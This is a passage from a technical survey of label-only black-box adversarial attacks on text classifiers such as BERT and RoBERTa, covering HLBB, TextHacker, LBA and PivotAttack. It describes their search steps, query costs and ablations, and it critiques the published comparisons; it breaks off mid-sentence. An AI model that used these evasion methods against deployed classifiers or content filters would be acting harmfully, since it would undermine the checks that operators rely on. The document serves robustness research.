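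Some of the researchers behind the particle swarm attack had already tried the conversion in *Learning to Attack* (Zang, Hou and colleagues, 2020). In both the genetic attack and the swarm, they replaced the change in the victim's score with a binary signal for success or failure. They used these versions as baselines for a new attack based on reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its choices according to the rewards they bring.

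The new attack keeps one set of probabilities for choosing which word to replace and another for choosing its synonym. At first, all words are equally likely to be chosen, and so are all the synonyms of a given word. The attack draws a set of swaps, makes them one by one and queries the victim after each. If none of the resulting texts flips the label, the attack gives each swap a reward equal to the fall in the victim's probability for the correct class, and makes the better-rewarded choices more likely in the next round.

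With label-only access, the attack can't compute that reward. Zang and colleagues instead give every unsuccessful swap a reward of −1, which they describe as workable, but they expect its performance to be very limited. They therefore first train the attack on a substitute classifier, a BERT model whose scores they can see, and carry over what it learns about which words and synonyms to choose. In the label-only experiments, the attack is guided largely by the BERT model's probabilities.

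The attacks targeted three language models larger than the BERT used in most of these studies. ALBERT judged the sentiment of sentences from film reviews (the SST-2 test set), XLNet sorted AG News items by topic, and RoBERTa classified sentence pairs from MNLI, which resembles SNLI but draws on more kinds of text. Each attack could change up to 25% of the words in a text and make up to 1,000 queries. The table gives the average number of queries, first when the model returned scores and then when it returned only labels.

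| Attack and source of synonyms | ALBERT, SST-2 | XLNet, AG News | RoBERTa, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic, word vectors | 366 / 299 | 640 / 557 | 228 / 163 |
| Reinforcement learning, word vectors | 84 / 70 | 78 / 55 | 48 / 50 |
| Particle swarm, HowNet | 178 / 159 | 212 / 117 | 72 / 66 |
| Reinforcement learning, HowNet | 81 / 51 | 93 / 57 | 39 / 28 |

The genetic attack used fewer queries on average after it lost its scores, but that average is hard to interpret without a success rate, and Zang and colleagues plot the success rates of the label-only attacks without giving figures. If every failed run had used all 1,000 queries, an average of 299 would mean that at least 70% of the attacks on ALBERT succeeded. But the average would also be low if failed runs stopped early, as they do in OpenAttack's version of the genetic attack when every fitness is 0. The experiment shows that the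 attack can run on a success signal, but these averages can't show how much worse it performs without scores.

They also attacked two commercial sentiment services, with a limit of 300 queries. The genetic attack averaged 28 queries with scores and 29 with only labels. These averages aren't directly comparable either, because the scores came from Microsoft Azure and the labels from Meaning Cloud.

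The results for the reinforcement-learning attack are clearer. It had a higher success rate than every baseline on every victim, whether the victim returned scores or only labels. Yet according to Yu and colleagues, it did well with scores and poorly with labels. They attribute this to labels seldom changing, which fits the invented review and the low expectations that Zang and colleagues had for a constant reward. But the attack that Zang and colleagues tested beat the other label-only attacks with help from a substitute model's scores, so its success is weak evidence about how much an attack can learn from labels alone.

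An attack without scores can often flip the label through random swaps, but the loss of scores affects the size of the edits. Yu and colleagues credit random initialisation for the high success rates of HLBB and TextHacker when queries are scarce. When Maheshwary and colleagues stopped HLBB after its random swaps, the flipped texts differed from the originals in 20.1% of words on IMDB, 24.3% on Yelp and 34.6% on SNLI. The complete attack reduced these figures to 3.1%, 6.7% and 16.7%. Without class probabilities, which can guide a search towards small edits from its first query, the attack has to find a large edit first and then shrink it.

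## The genetic attack that follows semantic similarity

Maheshwary and colleagues evolve a misclassified text back towards the original. They rank the candidates by semantic similarity to the original and use the victim classifier's label only to exclude those that are no longer misclassified.

### The objective

For an original text X and an altered text X*, HLBB tries to

maximise S(X, X*) subject to F(X*) ≠ F(X),

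where S is the similarity score and F is the label that the victim returns. The same problem fits into a single expression with a penalty term:

maximise S(X, X*) + δ(X*), where δ(X*) is 0 if the victim misclassifies X* and −∞ if it doesn't.

Suppose one altered text has a similarity of 0.95 to the original but keeps its correct label, while another has a similarity of 0.60 and changes the label. The first has a fitness of −∞ and the second has a fitness of 0.60. Any text that changes the label therefore ranks above every text that doesn't, regardless of how similar they are to the original.

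Semantic similarity varies almost continuously among the texts that flip the label, so the search can rank them. If fitness could only be 0 or 1, they would all tie. The attacker computes similarity with their own copy of the Universal Sentence Encoder, which requires no queries to the victim and works whether or not the victim returns probabilities.

However, this fitness function uses no information about the victim beyond whether it mislabels a text. Two texts that are equally similar to the original have the same fitness, even if the victim gives the wrong label a probability of 51% for one and 99% for the other.

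The idea of starting from a misclassified input and moving back towards the original came from attacks on image classifiers. *EvolBA* (2024) describes one of these, Boundary Attack, which searches at random for directions that lead towards the original image along the border between correct and incorrect predictions. Maheshwary and colleagues cite Boundary Attack in presenting HLBB. *TextDecepter* (Saxena, 2020) had presented a label-only attack on text earlier, in August 2020, although Maheshwary and colleagues believe that they are the first to study such attacks. TextDecepter looks for an important sentence and then for an important word within it, whereas HLBB uses similarity as fitness.

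| | 2018 attack | HLBB |
|---|---|---|
| Starting text | The original | A text that the victim already misclassifies |
| Wrong label | One chosen in advance | Any |
| Fitness | Probability of the wrong label | Similarity to the original |
| Population | 60 | 30 |
| Maximum number of generations | 20 | 100 |
| Result | The first text that flips the label | The most similar text found that flips the label |

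### Initialisation and reversion

HLBB draws its random swaps from up to 50 synonyms per word and leaves very common words, such as "the", unchanged. It queries the victim classifier after every swap. Since it can swap at most 30% of the words, this takes at most 6 queries for a 20-word sentence and about 64 for an average-length IMDB review.

If the label hasn't flipped by then, the published algorithm doesn't try again. The later stages only improve texts that already flip the label, so the first stage sets an upper limit on the success rate. In *TextHoaxer*, Ye, Miao and colleagues (2022) gave six attacks the same random initialisation, and each victim model had the same accuracy under all six. The attacks differed only in how close their altered texts were to the originals.

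Later studies seem to have dropped the 30% limit. *HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes swapping nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs until the label flips. Against WordCNN, its randomly initialised texts differed from the originals in 31.0% of words on IMDB and 43.5% on AG News.

The reversion step then removes swaps that the flip doesn't need:

1. It restores each original word on its own, leaving the other swaps in place, and queries the victim.
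2. It drops the restorations that bring back the correct label, and ranks the others by the similarity of the resulting text.
3. It makes the remaining restorations one after another in that order, and stops just before the first that would bring back the correct label.

This takes at most two queries per changed word. One answer in the first step is known in advance. Initialisation stopped at the swap that flipped the label, so undoing only that swap always restores the correct label.

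Liu and colleagues object that the ranking becomes out of date, because each restoration changes how much similarity would be gained by restoring the other words. Their attack ranks the remaining words again after every restoration, which takes up to m(m + 1)/2 queries for m changed words. For 20 changed words, that is up to 210 queries, compared with HLBB's 40.

Another drawback is that HLBB stops restoring words when one restoration brings back the correct label, so the words further down the list stay changed, even if the search could have restored some of them.

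### The genetic stage

In the 2018 attack, mutation looks for the synonym that most raises the wrong label's probability. In HLBB, it looks for the replacement that brings the text closest to the original. It works on one changed position at a time:

1. It restores the original word and queries the victim. If the text still flips, the original word stays.
2. Otherwise, it tries every synonym of the original word, queries the victim each time and drops the versions that get the correct label.
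3. From the rest, it picks the version with the highest similarity, provided this is at least as high as before.

The current synonym always passes this test, so mutation never lowers the similarity. Every replacement is a synonym of the original word, so a word can't drift from one neighbour to the next as it can in the 2018 attack.

The first population comes from mutating the starting text once at each changed position. A text with three changed words therefore starts with three candidates. Each later generation goes as follows:

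1. The candidate with the highest similarity survives unchanged.
2. The algorithm draws two parents. If z_i is the similarity of candidate i, its chance of becoming a parent is e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all candidates. This formula is known as the softmax.
3. Crossover builds 29 children from the two parents. The algorithm discards children that the victim classifies correctly.
4. Each remaining child mutates at one random position among those changed at the start, unless that position already has its original word.

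The search runs for at most 100 generations, with at most 25 mutations per position.

If taken literally, these steps produce all 29 children from a single pair of parents, whereas the 2018 attack draws a new pair for each child. Two parents that differ at d positions can produce at most 2^d different texts. If they differ in two words, the 29 children can have at most four different texts among them, two of which are copies of the parents.

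### One generation on a short review

The review, labels and similarities in this example are invented. The victim classifier correctly labels this 14-word review positive: "The film has a charming cast, strong dialogue and a clever, deeply satisfying ending."

Initialisation may change up to four words. It replaces "ending" with "termination", "charming" with "cute" and "strong" with "forceful", and the label stays positive. Replacing "clever" with "cunning" then flips the label to negative. The text now differs from the original in 29% of its words, so it would not yet count as a success under Maheshwary and colleagues' 25% limit.

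Of the four replaced words, only "clever" brings back the positive label when restored on its own. Among the other three, restoring "ending" increases similarity the most, followed by "charming" and "strong". The algorithm therefore restores "ending" first. It then tries restoring "charming" as well, which turns the label positive, so the reversion step ends without testing "strong", which could have been restored instead.

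| Text | Replacement words | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| After initialisation | cute, forceful, cunning, termination | 0.65 |
| After reversion | cute, forceful, cunning | 0.79 |
| Candidate A, mutated at "charming" | endearing, forceful, cunning | 0.82 |
| Candidate B, mutated at "strong" | cute, cunning | 0.85 |
| Candidate C, mutated at "clever" | cute, forceful, shrewd | 0.83 |
| Child of B and C | cute, shrewd | 0.89 |
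| The same child after mutation | endearing, shrewd | 0.92 |

All seven texts get the label "negative". Mutation at "strong" restores the original word, which the reversion step had missed. At "charming" and "clever", restoring the original word turns the label positive, so mutation uses the best synonym instead.

Candidate B survives as the most similar of the three. If B and C become the parents, about a quarter of the children combine B's restored "strong" with C's "shrewd". In one of these children, mutation then replaces "cute", the substitute for "charming", with "endearing". In one generation, the number of changed words falls from three to two and the similarity rises from 0.79 to 0.92.

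### Where the selection pressure comes from

The softmax hardly affects which candidates become parents. With similarities of 0.82, 0.85 and 0.83, the chances are 33%, 34% and 33%. A wider spread of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 gives

| Similarity z | e^z | Chance of being drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.460 | 0.37 |
| 0.80 | 2.226 | 0.33 |
| 0.70 | 2.014 | 0.30 |

Choosing uniformly at random among these three would give parents with an average similarity of 0.800, and the softmax raises it to 0.807. If one candidate in a population of 30 has a similarity of 0.90 and the rest have 0.80, the softmax gives it a 3.7% chance of being drawn, compared with 3.3% under uniform choice.

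When similarities lie between 0 and 1, weighting candidates by the exponential of their similarity makes the best at most e, or about 2.7, times as likely to be drawn as the worst. The 2018 attack has no such limit, because its selection depends on the ratios of the classifier's probabilities.

An attacker could strengthen the selection by dividing the similarities by a number below 1, called a temperature, before applying the exponential. Morris and colleagues list a temperature of 0.3 for their version of the 2018 attack. With that temperature, the chances in the table would become 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23.

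Most of HLBB's progress must therefore come from other steps. Mutation compares up to 50 synonyms and takes the best one that passes. In the invented review, one mutation raised the similarity by 0.03, about four times the 0.007 gained by the softmax in the table. HLBB then keeps the best candidate, so the population can't lose such a gain.

A further filter may add to the pressure. As the paper describes it, the filter discards children that fail to flip the label "and also" have a lower similarity than the best candidate. A child that doesn't flip the label must be discarded anyway, so the phrase probably means that failing either test is enough. Each child would then have to match the best similarity so far before it could mutate, which would be much stricter than the softmax.

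Under either reading, HLBB uses similarity mainly to choose words. Its search resembles repeatedly improving a single text, except that crossover occasionally combines improvements from two candidates.

### Queries per generation

Mutation also uses the most queries. In each generation, each of the 29 children needs one query after crossover, one to test restoring the original word and, if that fails, up to 50 to test synonyms, for a total of up to 1,508. The total is lower when the part-of-speech filter removes synonyms or when some children need no mutation.

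At that rate, 100 generations would take about 150,000 queries. The limit of 25 mutations per position can end the search much earlier, but the paper doesn't make clear whether it applies to the whole population or to each candidate. An average IMDB review has about 13 changed words after reversion. If the limit applies to the whole population, the search can make 325 mutations (25 for each of the 13 words), which would take about 11 generations and up to 16,600 queries. The 2018 attack uses at most 6,160 queries.

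Maheshwary and colleagues report no query counts and set no query budget. Jin and colleagues report that their attack, which uses class probabilities, averaged 1,134 queries per text against BERT on IMDB. HLBB can use more than that in one generation.

HLBB could use fewer queries. The paper describes testing the synonyms on the victim classifier first and then comparing their similarities, but queries are limited and similarity computations are not. An attacker could compute all 50 similarities first, discard the synonyms that make the text less similar to the original, and query the rest from most to least similar until one flips the label. This would give the same replacement. If ten synonyms improved the similarity and the third most similar was the first to flip the label, the search would take 3 queries instead of 50.

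Ye and colleagues criticise the use of a population because the attack repeatedly uses queries to test the same operation on different candidates. In the invented review, children with the same words would each test the same synonyms of "charming". Storing the victim's answers would avoid exact repeats, but children that differ in even one other word would still need separate tests.

Liu and colleagues also object to the large set of candidates, and their attack keeps only one text. For each changed word, it first samples five synonyms instead of testing every available one. HLBB has also become less common as a baseline. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) cites it as an example of a population-based attack but leaves it out of the seven label-only attacks it compares and combines.

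### How the search gets stuck

Guo et al. and Liu et al. both write that HLBB easily falls into a local optimum, a text that no single step can improve although a better one exists. Neither paper gives a worked example, but the mutation rule shows how this can happen.

In the invented review, the search has reached "endearing" and "shrewd", with a similarity of 0.92. Suppose that changing only "clever" to "devious" would flip the label and give a similarity of 0.94. If the search first replaces "shrewd" with "devious" while "endearing" is still in the text, the similarity falls to 0.89, so mutation rejects the change. Restoring "charming" first also fails, because "shrewd" alone doesn't flip the label.

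With access to scores, the attacker could see that "devious" pushes the victim much further towards "negative" than "shrewd" does, and so might allow another original word to be restored. Both synonyms produce the same label, so the label-only search chooses "shrewd" for its greater similarity. Because the search always takes the most similar synonym that still flips the label, it tends to stay close to the decision boundary, where it has little room to restore other words.

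Crossover can introduce the better synonym, "devious", if another candidate already contains it, but mutation at "clever" keeps choosing "shrewd". A candidate would contain "devious" only if its other words had made "shrewd" fail. The population may contain few such candidates, because all candidates descend from one starting text and a single pair of parents can dominate a generation.

The choice of starting text therefore matters. Maheshwary and colleagues tested this by letting initialisation use random words from the whole vocabulary instead of synonyms. Against BERT, the final texts were worse on all three test sets:

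| Test set | Words changed: synonym start | Words changed: random-word start | Similarity: synonym start | Similarity: random-word start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.1% | 3.7% | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Yelp | 6.7% | 15.3% | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| MR | 10.7% | 18.0% | 0.67 | 0.53 |

On Yelp, a poor start more than doubled the number of changed words, which suggests that the genetic stage does not reliably find the best text. *EvolBA* reports a similar problem with label-only attacks on images, where a bad starting image can lead to a poor local solution that is hard to escape even with many queries. *LimeAttack* (2023) makes the same criticism of two-stage text attacks, including HLBB, and proposes building the adversarial text directly from the original.

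### What each stage contributes

Maheshwary and colleagues measured the stages separately in an ablation, removing parts of the attack on BERT to see what they contributed. Each cell gives the average share of words changed, followed by the average similarity.

| Stages used | IMDB | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialisation only | 20.1%, 0.60 | 24.3%, 0.57 | 34.6%, 0.22 |
| Initialisation and reversion | 6.0%, 0.80 | 9.7%, 0.74 | 21.0%, 0.26 |
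| Initialisation and genetic stage | 4.2%, 0.81 | 7.2%, 0.74 | 18.0%, 0.37 |
| All three | 3.1%, 0.89 | 6.7%, 0.80 | 16.7%, 0.45 |

For an IMDB review of average length, initialisation changes about 43 words, reversion cuts this to 13 and the genetic stage cuts it to 7. Reversion therefore accounts for about 83% of the reduction on IMDB, compared with 83% on Yelp and 76% on SNLI. Reversion uses at most two queries per changed word, or about 86 for the 43 words.

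The genetic stage matters more for similarity, particularly on SNLI, where reversion raises similarity by only 0.04 and the genetic stage adds 0.19. This is probably because the average text has eight words, so a perturbation rate of 21.0% means fewer than two changes. That leaves little to revert, and similarity depends mainly on which synonyms replace the one or two words that have to differ. The genetic stage compares these synonyms during mutation.

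Without the reversion step, the genetic stage still achieves most of the improvement, reaching 4.2% on IMDB compared with 3.1% for the full attack. This doesn't make reverting words unimportant, because only the separate pass before the genetic search is omitted, and every mutation still starts by trying to restore the original word. Without that pass, the genetic search ran at least five times slower.

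Liu and colleagues found a much larger effect when they removed reversion from their own attack. Against WordCNN, with a budget of 1,000 queries, the share of changed words rose from 3.3% to 17.2% on IMDB and from 6.3% to 19.3% on Yelp. When they kept reversion but chose randomly among the synonyms that still flipped the label, instead of searching for better ones, the share was only 3.9% on IMDB and 7.9% on Yelp. In both attacks, undoing unnecessary swaps accounts for most of the reduction in changed words.

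The text of the HLBB paper reports a somewhat larger benefit from the genetic stage than its table shows. The text gives an average reduction of 4.4 percentage points in words changed and an average increase of 0.16 in similarity, but the averages over the three test sets in the table are 3.4 points and 0.11. Maheshwary and colleagues say that results were similar for other test sets and victim models, so the averages in the text may include those.

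The ablation removes the whole genetic stage, so it can't separate the effect of selection and crossover from that of mutation. A better test would apply HLBB's mutation repeatedly to a single text, with the same number of queries. The weak softmax and the strong choice of synonyms suggest that this simpler search would recover much of the gain, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

### The original results

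Maheshwary and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each test set. The table shows their results against BERT beside the results they list for the attack by Jin and colleagues, which had access to the classifier's scores.

| Test set | Accuracy before attack | After HLBB | Words changed by HLBB | After Jin's attack | Words changed by Jin's attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0% | 7.4% | 10.7% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
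| AG News | 94.2% | 5.8% | 12.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% |
| Yahoo | 79.1% | 8.0% | 4.5% | 18.2% | 17.7% |
| Yelp | 96.5% | 5.2% | 6.37% | 6.6% | 13.9% |
| IMDB | 90.0% | 1.1% | 3.13% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| SNLI | 89.1% | 5.2% | 16.7% | 4.0% | 18.5% |

On IMDB, HLBB flipped nearly 99% of the correctly classified reviews while changing an average of about seven words in each. This shows that an attacker who sees only labels can find small edits to long texts when queries are unlimited. On SNLI, HLBB left BERT with slightly higher accuracy than Jin's attack did.

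Maheshwary and colleagues also ran HLBB on 10% of the training texts from IMDB and SNLI, added the altered texts to the training data and retrained BERT. They report that accuracy under a new HLBB attack rose by 15% and that the attack had to change 10% more words. By contrast, the 2018 retraining experiment had found no improvement in robustness.

### Problems with the comparisons

HLBB lowers the perturbation rate by about 29% on average compared with Jin's attack, across the 24 combinations of test set and victim in Maheshwary and colleagues' table. They write that the reduction is "atleast 33%" across all test sets and victims, but it reaches 33% in only nine of the 24. On SNLI, against a sentence-pair classifier called InferSent, HLBB changed slightly more words than Jin's attack, 18.2% compared with 18.0%.

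They also write that HLBB lowers the accuracy left after the attack by at least 32% in every case. But HLBB left the victim model with higher accuracy than Jin's attack did in four of the 24 combinations, and with equal accuracy in two more.

The comparison with the particle swarm attack has similar problems. Maheshwary and colleagues say that HLBB's success rate on IMDB and SNLI is 10% higher than the swarm attack's, with fewer changed words. But on IMDB, the success rates against BERT are almost equal, at 98.9% for HLBB and 98.7% for the swarm. On SNLI, HLBB succeeds more often (94.8% compared with 78.9%) but changes more words (16.7% compared with 11.7%).

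For the 2018 genetic attack, the paper lists the same IMDB and SNLI figures that Alzantot and colleagues published. Their IMDB figures come from shortened reviews with a 20% limit on changes, whereas HLBB attacked full reviews with a 25% limit.

The victim models also differed. The HLBB paper lists the 2018 result for SNLI under InferSent, but Alzantot and colleagues attacked a simpler network that summed word vectors. The mistake may come from Jin and colleagues, who had earlier listed the 2018 figures under InferSent. The gap between the 2018 attack's 70.0% and HLBB's 96.6% on InferSent therefore can't show that similarity is a better fitness function than the wrong label's probability.

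Most of the figures for Jin's attack also match those in the original paper, where the attack had to keep the similarity above a threshold. HLBB had no such threshold, so a closer comparison is with the results Jin and colleagues report without it, again for attacks on BERT.

| Test set | Jin's attack with threshold | Jin's attack without threshold | HLBB |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 11.5% accuracy, 16.7% of words changed | 6.2%, 14.8% | 7.4%, 10.7% |
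| IMDB | 13.6%, 6.1% | 11.2%, 4.0% | 1.1%, 3.1% |
| SNLI | 4.0%, 18.5% | 3.6%, 18.3% | 5.2%, 16.7% |

Without the threshold, Jin's attack lowers BERT's accuracy further than HLBB does on both MR and SNLI, although it changes more words. HLBB still performs clearly better on IMDB, but it could use many more queries there.

Even HLBB's similarity scores, which it maximises directly, are not always much higher than those of Jin's attack with the threshold. Jin's attack follows class probabilities and treats similarity only as a minimum requirement. HLBB averaged 0.89 on IMDB, 0.80 on Yelp and 0.67 on MR, against 0.86, 0.74 and 0.65 for Jin's attack. Both averaged 0.45 on SNLI. The averages cover only successful attacks, so they may describe somewhat different texts.

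## Fitness signals recovered from labels

HLBB uses semantic similarity as its fitness, so it can't account for the victim classifier's confidence in a label or which words the label depends on. Later attacks recover some of this information from labels, either by storing the results of earlier queries or by making extra queries and averaging the results.

### Counting changed words

TextHacker, the attack by Yu and colleagues, drops similarity and counts words instead. The fitness of an altered text x′ is

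F(x′) = 1 − d(x′, x) if x′ flips the label, and 0 if it doesn't,

where d is the perturbation rate. The count needs no queries beyond the one that checks the label, and no sentence encoder. Yu and colleagues report that HLBB and TextHoaxer, which both compute similarity during the search, used seven times as much processor capacity.

Every text has a fitness of 0 until the first label flip. After that, the count of changed words is a coarser measure than semantic similarity. In the invented 14-word review, the version with "cute" and "shrewd" and the version with "endearing" and "shrewd" each have two changed words, so both have a fitness of 1 − 2/14, or 0.86, although the second ranked higher on similarity.

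The ties can help, though. HLBB got stuck in that example because replacing "shrewd" with "devious" would have lowered the similarity, although "devious" alone was enough to flip the label. TextHacker can make this replacement because it leaves the count unchanged and the search step accepts any text that the victim still misclassifies. It can then restore "charming", which raises the fitness to 0.93.

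An experiment by Yu and colleagues on BERT and IMDB fits this explanation. When the search could only restore original words, not switch between synonyms, the final texts differed from the originals in 5.3% of words instead of 3.4%.

TextHacker's ablations all use the number of changed words as the fitness, so they don't show how well the same search would work with similarity instead. On IMDB, TextHacker changed fewer words than HLBB but produced texts with lower similarity, which would be expected if each search does best on the measure it optimises.

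### Learning from earlier flips

TextHacker keeps a weight table to learn which words the flip depends on. The table has a row for each word of the text and five columns, one for the original word and one for each of its four permitted synonyms. All weights are 0 when the first flip occurs.

Each search step starts from a misclassified text and picks up to five of its changed words. The chance of picking word i is proportional to 1 − σ(W_i), where W_i is the total of row i and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so words with low totals come up more often. The step replaces each chosen word with the original or with another candidate, favouring candidates with high weights, and queries the victim once. The answer then changes the weights, with r set to 0.5:

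| Answer | Word put in | Word taken out | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still misclassified | +r | −2r | −r |
| Correct label returns | −r | +2r | +r |

The table combines two rules. A word that keeps the text misclassified gains weight, so the search uses it more. A position where a change does not affect the label loses weight overall, so the search returns to it sooner and may restore the original word.

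Suppose the search on the invented review starts with all four changes in place: "cute", "forceful", "cunning" and "termination". It replaces "forceful" with "sturdy", and the label stays negative. With the other weights still at their starting values, it then tries restoring "clever", and the label turns positive. The row for "strong" now totals −0.5 and the row for "clever" totals 0.5. In the next step, a single pick would have a 31% chance of choosing "strong", a 19% chance of choosing "clever", and a 25% chance of choosing each of the other two.

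However, when a step changes five words, it gets only one label, so the attack attributes the result to all five. If one of the changes restores the correct label, the table also marks the other four positions as important, and only later steps with different combinations can correct this.

The record costs no extra queries, because the search has to check those labels anyway. Yu and colleagues tested it on BERT and IMDB with 2,000 queries per text:

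| Version | Success rate | Words changed | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight table with a simple greedy search | 22.4% | 11.9% | 0.715 |
| Full search without the weight table | 79.6% | 6.2% | 0.775 |
| Full search with the weight table | 81.5% | 3.4% | 0.823 |

For a review of average length, the table reduces the number of changed words from about 13 to 7. It barely affects the success rate, which depends mostly on whether random initialisation finds a text that changes the classifier's label.

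Yu and colleagues also replaced their search step with what they present as HLBB's mutation, and the share of changed words rose to 6.1%. But they describe that mutation as random substitution, whereas HLBB picks the most similar synonym that keeps the label flipped. Since the result is almost the same as the one without the weight table, the experiment probably just tests the table again and provides little evidence about HLBB.

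For one MR review, the learned weights and the word importance calculated from BERT's probabilities agreed on the most important words. This is direct evidence that an attack can recover some of the information in the scores from labels, but it comes from a single illustrative example.

LBA, the attack by Guo and colleagues, uses earlier flips to decide which texts deserve a query. It replaces one randomly chosen changed word with a random synonym and rates the result x′ by

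π(x′) = A(x′) · Q(x′, x).

Q stands for quality. It is a weighted sum of similarity (0.25), the reduction in changed words (0.50), grammar (0.15) and perplexity (0.10), a measure of how unlikely a language model finds the text. As printed, the perplexity term rises as the text becomes less fluent, so the formula probably lacks a minus sign. A is the flip history:

A(x′) = e^(f(j)) / (e^(f(1)) + … + e^(f(n))),

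where j is the position just changed and f(j) is the number of times that position has appeared among those that flip the label.

LBA takes the ratio of π for the new text to π for the current one, adjusts it for the change in similarity, and accepts the new text with a probability that depends on the result. This procedure is modelled on Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard way to draw samples from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. LBA sends only accepted texts to the victim, so a useful history reduces the number of queries.

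The exponential gives the history a lot of influence. A position with five recorded flips gets e² (about 7.4) times the weight of one with three. Unlike in HLBB's softmax, this advantage has no upper limit, because the counts can keep growing. The counts are also totals, not rates, so a position can gain weight because the search tried it more often.

LBA uses each accepted text as its next starting point, even if the victim model classifies that text correctly. It can therefore cross back over the decision boundary and flip the label somewhere else, so it can escape the local optima that trap HLBB.

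Guo and colleagues measured how often accepted texts flipped the label when LBA attacked BERT on MR:

| Guide | Accepted texts that flip | Words changed | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 21.77% | 16.57% | 0.835 |
| Flip history only | 30.56% | 19.59% | 0.828 |
| Both | 28.84% | 14.03% | 0.848 |

The paper gives the budget as 100 queries, but the figures for the full attack match its results for 50. Using flip history alone wastes the fewest queries but leaves the most words changed, because it doesn't reward smaller edits. Adding a measure of quality slightly lowers the share of flips and cuts the number of changed words by more than a quarter. Flip history therefore seems useful for choosing queries, but the final text still needs a separate measure of quality.

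### Averaging labels over random changes

One label can't show how close the victim came to a different answer, but the labels of many slightly different copies can. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used this idea on images. Their attack starts from an image of the wrong class that it wants the victim to return, and moves it towards the original. At each point it adds small random noise to the image x and computes a proxy score,

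Ŝ(x) = (1/n) · [R(x + μδ₁) + … + R(x + μδ_n)],

where δ₁ to δ_n are random noise patterns, μ sets their strength, and R is higher when the target class ranks higher in the victim's answer. If the victim returns only its top label, R has two possible values, and the proxy score amounts to the share of noisy copies that get the target label. An image deep inside the target class keeps its label under nearly all the noise, while one close to the boundary often loses it.

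The attack then uses the proxy score in place of the missing probability. Each score takes 50 queries, and each estimate of the best direction to move in takes 50 scores, so one step takes about 2,500 queries. On ImageNet, the attack reached the target class for 90% of 100 images with a median of 2.7 million queries. When Ilyas and colleagues gave a similar attack the probability of the top class, it succeeded on 93.6% of 1,000 images with a median of 49,624 queries. The label-only median is about 54 times as large, which is close to the 50 labels that replace each probability.

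The cost comes from sampling error. If a fraction p of all possible copies would get a certain label, an estimate from n copies has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

| Copies queried | Standard error if p = 0.5 | Standard error if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

An attacker needs 100 copies of each text, or 200 queries in total, to tell a true stability of 0.9 from one of 0.8 with a gap of two standard errors. With score access, one query per text gives the victim's probabilities without sampling error. As a fitness function for HLBB, stability would separate the candidates that similarity can't, but scoring a population of 30 with 50 copies each would add 1,500 queries to every generation.

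Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, apply averaging to text and use it to choose words. They look for a small "pivot set" S of words that hold the prediction in place. For each candidate set, the attack keeps the words in S, randomly replaces other words with a marker for an unknown word, and asks how often the label stays the same. The expected share is the retention precision:

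p_S = the probability that f(z) = f(x), where z is a random copy of x that keeps every word in S.

This signal is available before the attack has found any adversarial text. Masking many words in a copy of the text sometimes changes the label, and the signal comes from which words were masked in those cases.

The search for S proceeds in three stages:

1. The attack masks words at random with nothing protected. If the label is so stable that a flip looks unlikely, it returns an empty pivot set.
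2. It tries adding each word to the set and keeps the one that gives the highest retention precision.
3. It repeats the second stage until it is confident that p_S exceeds a threshold, or until it has used its quota of queries.

In one MR example, the attack first selects "great". Keeping only that word doesn't stabilise the label enough, so the attack adds "character", and the pair passes the threshold.

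Estimating every candidate equally well would waste queries, so Liang and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines. Their method, KL-LUCB, computes a range of plausible values for each candidate and spends the next queries on the leading candidate and its closest rival. For the first stage, the lower end of the range is the smallest q for which

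p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) < −log(δ)/N,

where p is the observed share, N the number of copies and δ the accepted risk of error. If 20 out of 20 copies keep their label and δ is 0.1, the lower end is 0.89. Twenty identical answers therefore still leave room for about one flip in nine copies.

A budget of 100 queries allows only rough estimates. Giving 20 candidate words five queries each would use the whole budget and leave a standard error of 0.13 for a word with a retention precision of 0.9. The bandit method wastes fewer queries, but a quota often forces it to return its best guess so far.

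Retention precision identifies words that are enough to keep the label, but these are not always the words an attacker must replace to change it. In a review that contains both "great" and "wonderful", either word might be enough for a positive label, so replacing only one would not change the label. Masking also measures the effect of removing a word, whereas an attacker replaces it with a synonym that may have the same effect on the victim classifier.

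Liang and colleagues tested the pivot set by choosing its words at random. Against WordLSTM with 100 queries, the success rate fell from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp and from 50.6% to 46.0% on MR. With 1,000 texts sampled from each test set, each difference would be about twice its standard error if the runs were independent, so the gain from the original selection method is probably real but small. With random words, the attack still succeeded more than four-fifths as often as the full attack.

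In a second ablation, with 300 queries, removing the bandit method lowered the success rate from 15.2% to 13.6% on Yelp and from 49.8% to 46.3% on MR. Removing the first stage, which screens out stable texts, lowered it to 13.8% and 47.9%. Liang and colleagues attribute the second result to wasted queries, but queries are limited per text, so giving up on one text leaves no extra queries for the others. The screening could help if the attack spends the saved queries on other words in the same text.

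### Distance and direction to the decision boundary

Another way to get a continuous number from labels is to measure how far an input is from the decision boundary. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, do this for images. For an original image x₀ with label y₀ and a direction θ, they define

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x₀ + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ y₀.

The function g(θ) is the distance an attacker must travel in direction θ before the label flips. The label changes abruptly at the boundary, but g usually changes smoothly with θ, so an attacker can minimise g step by step.

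A binary search finds the distance at which the label changes. The attacker starts with one point that has the correct label and another further out that doesn't, queries the midpoint, and keeps the half that contains the change. Ten queries narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width. The two possible labels are about equally likely at each midpoint, so each query gives close to one bit of information.

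To improve the direction, the attack nudges it by a small random vector u and measures the distance again:

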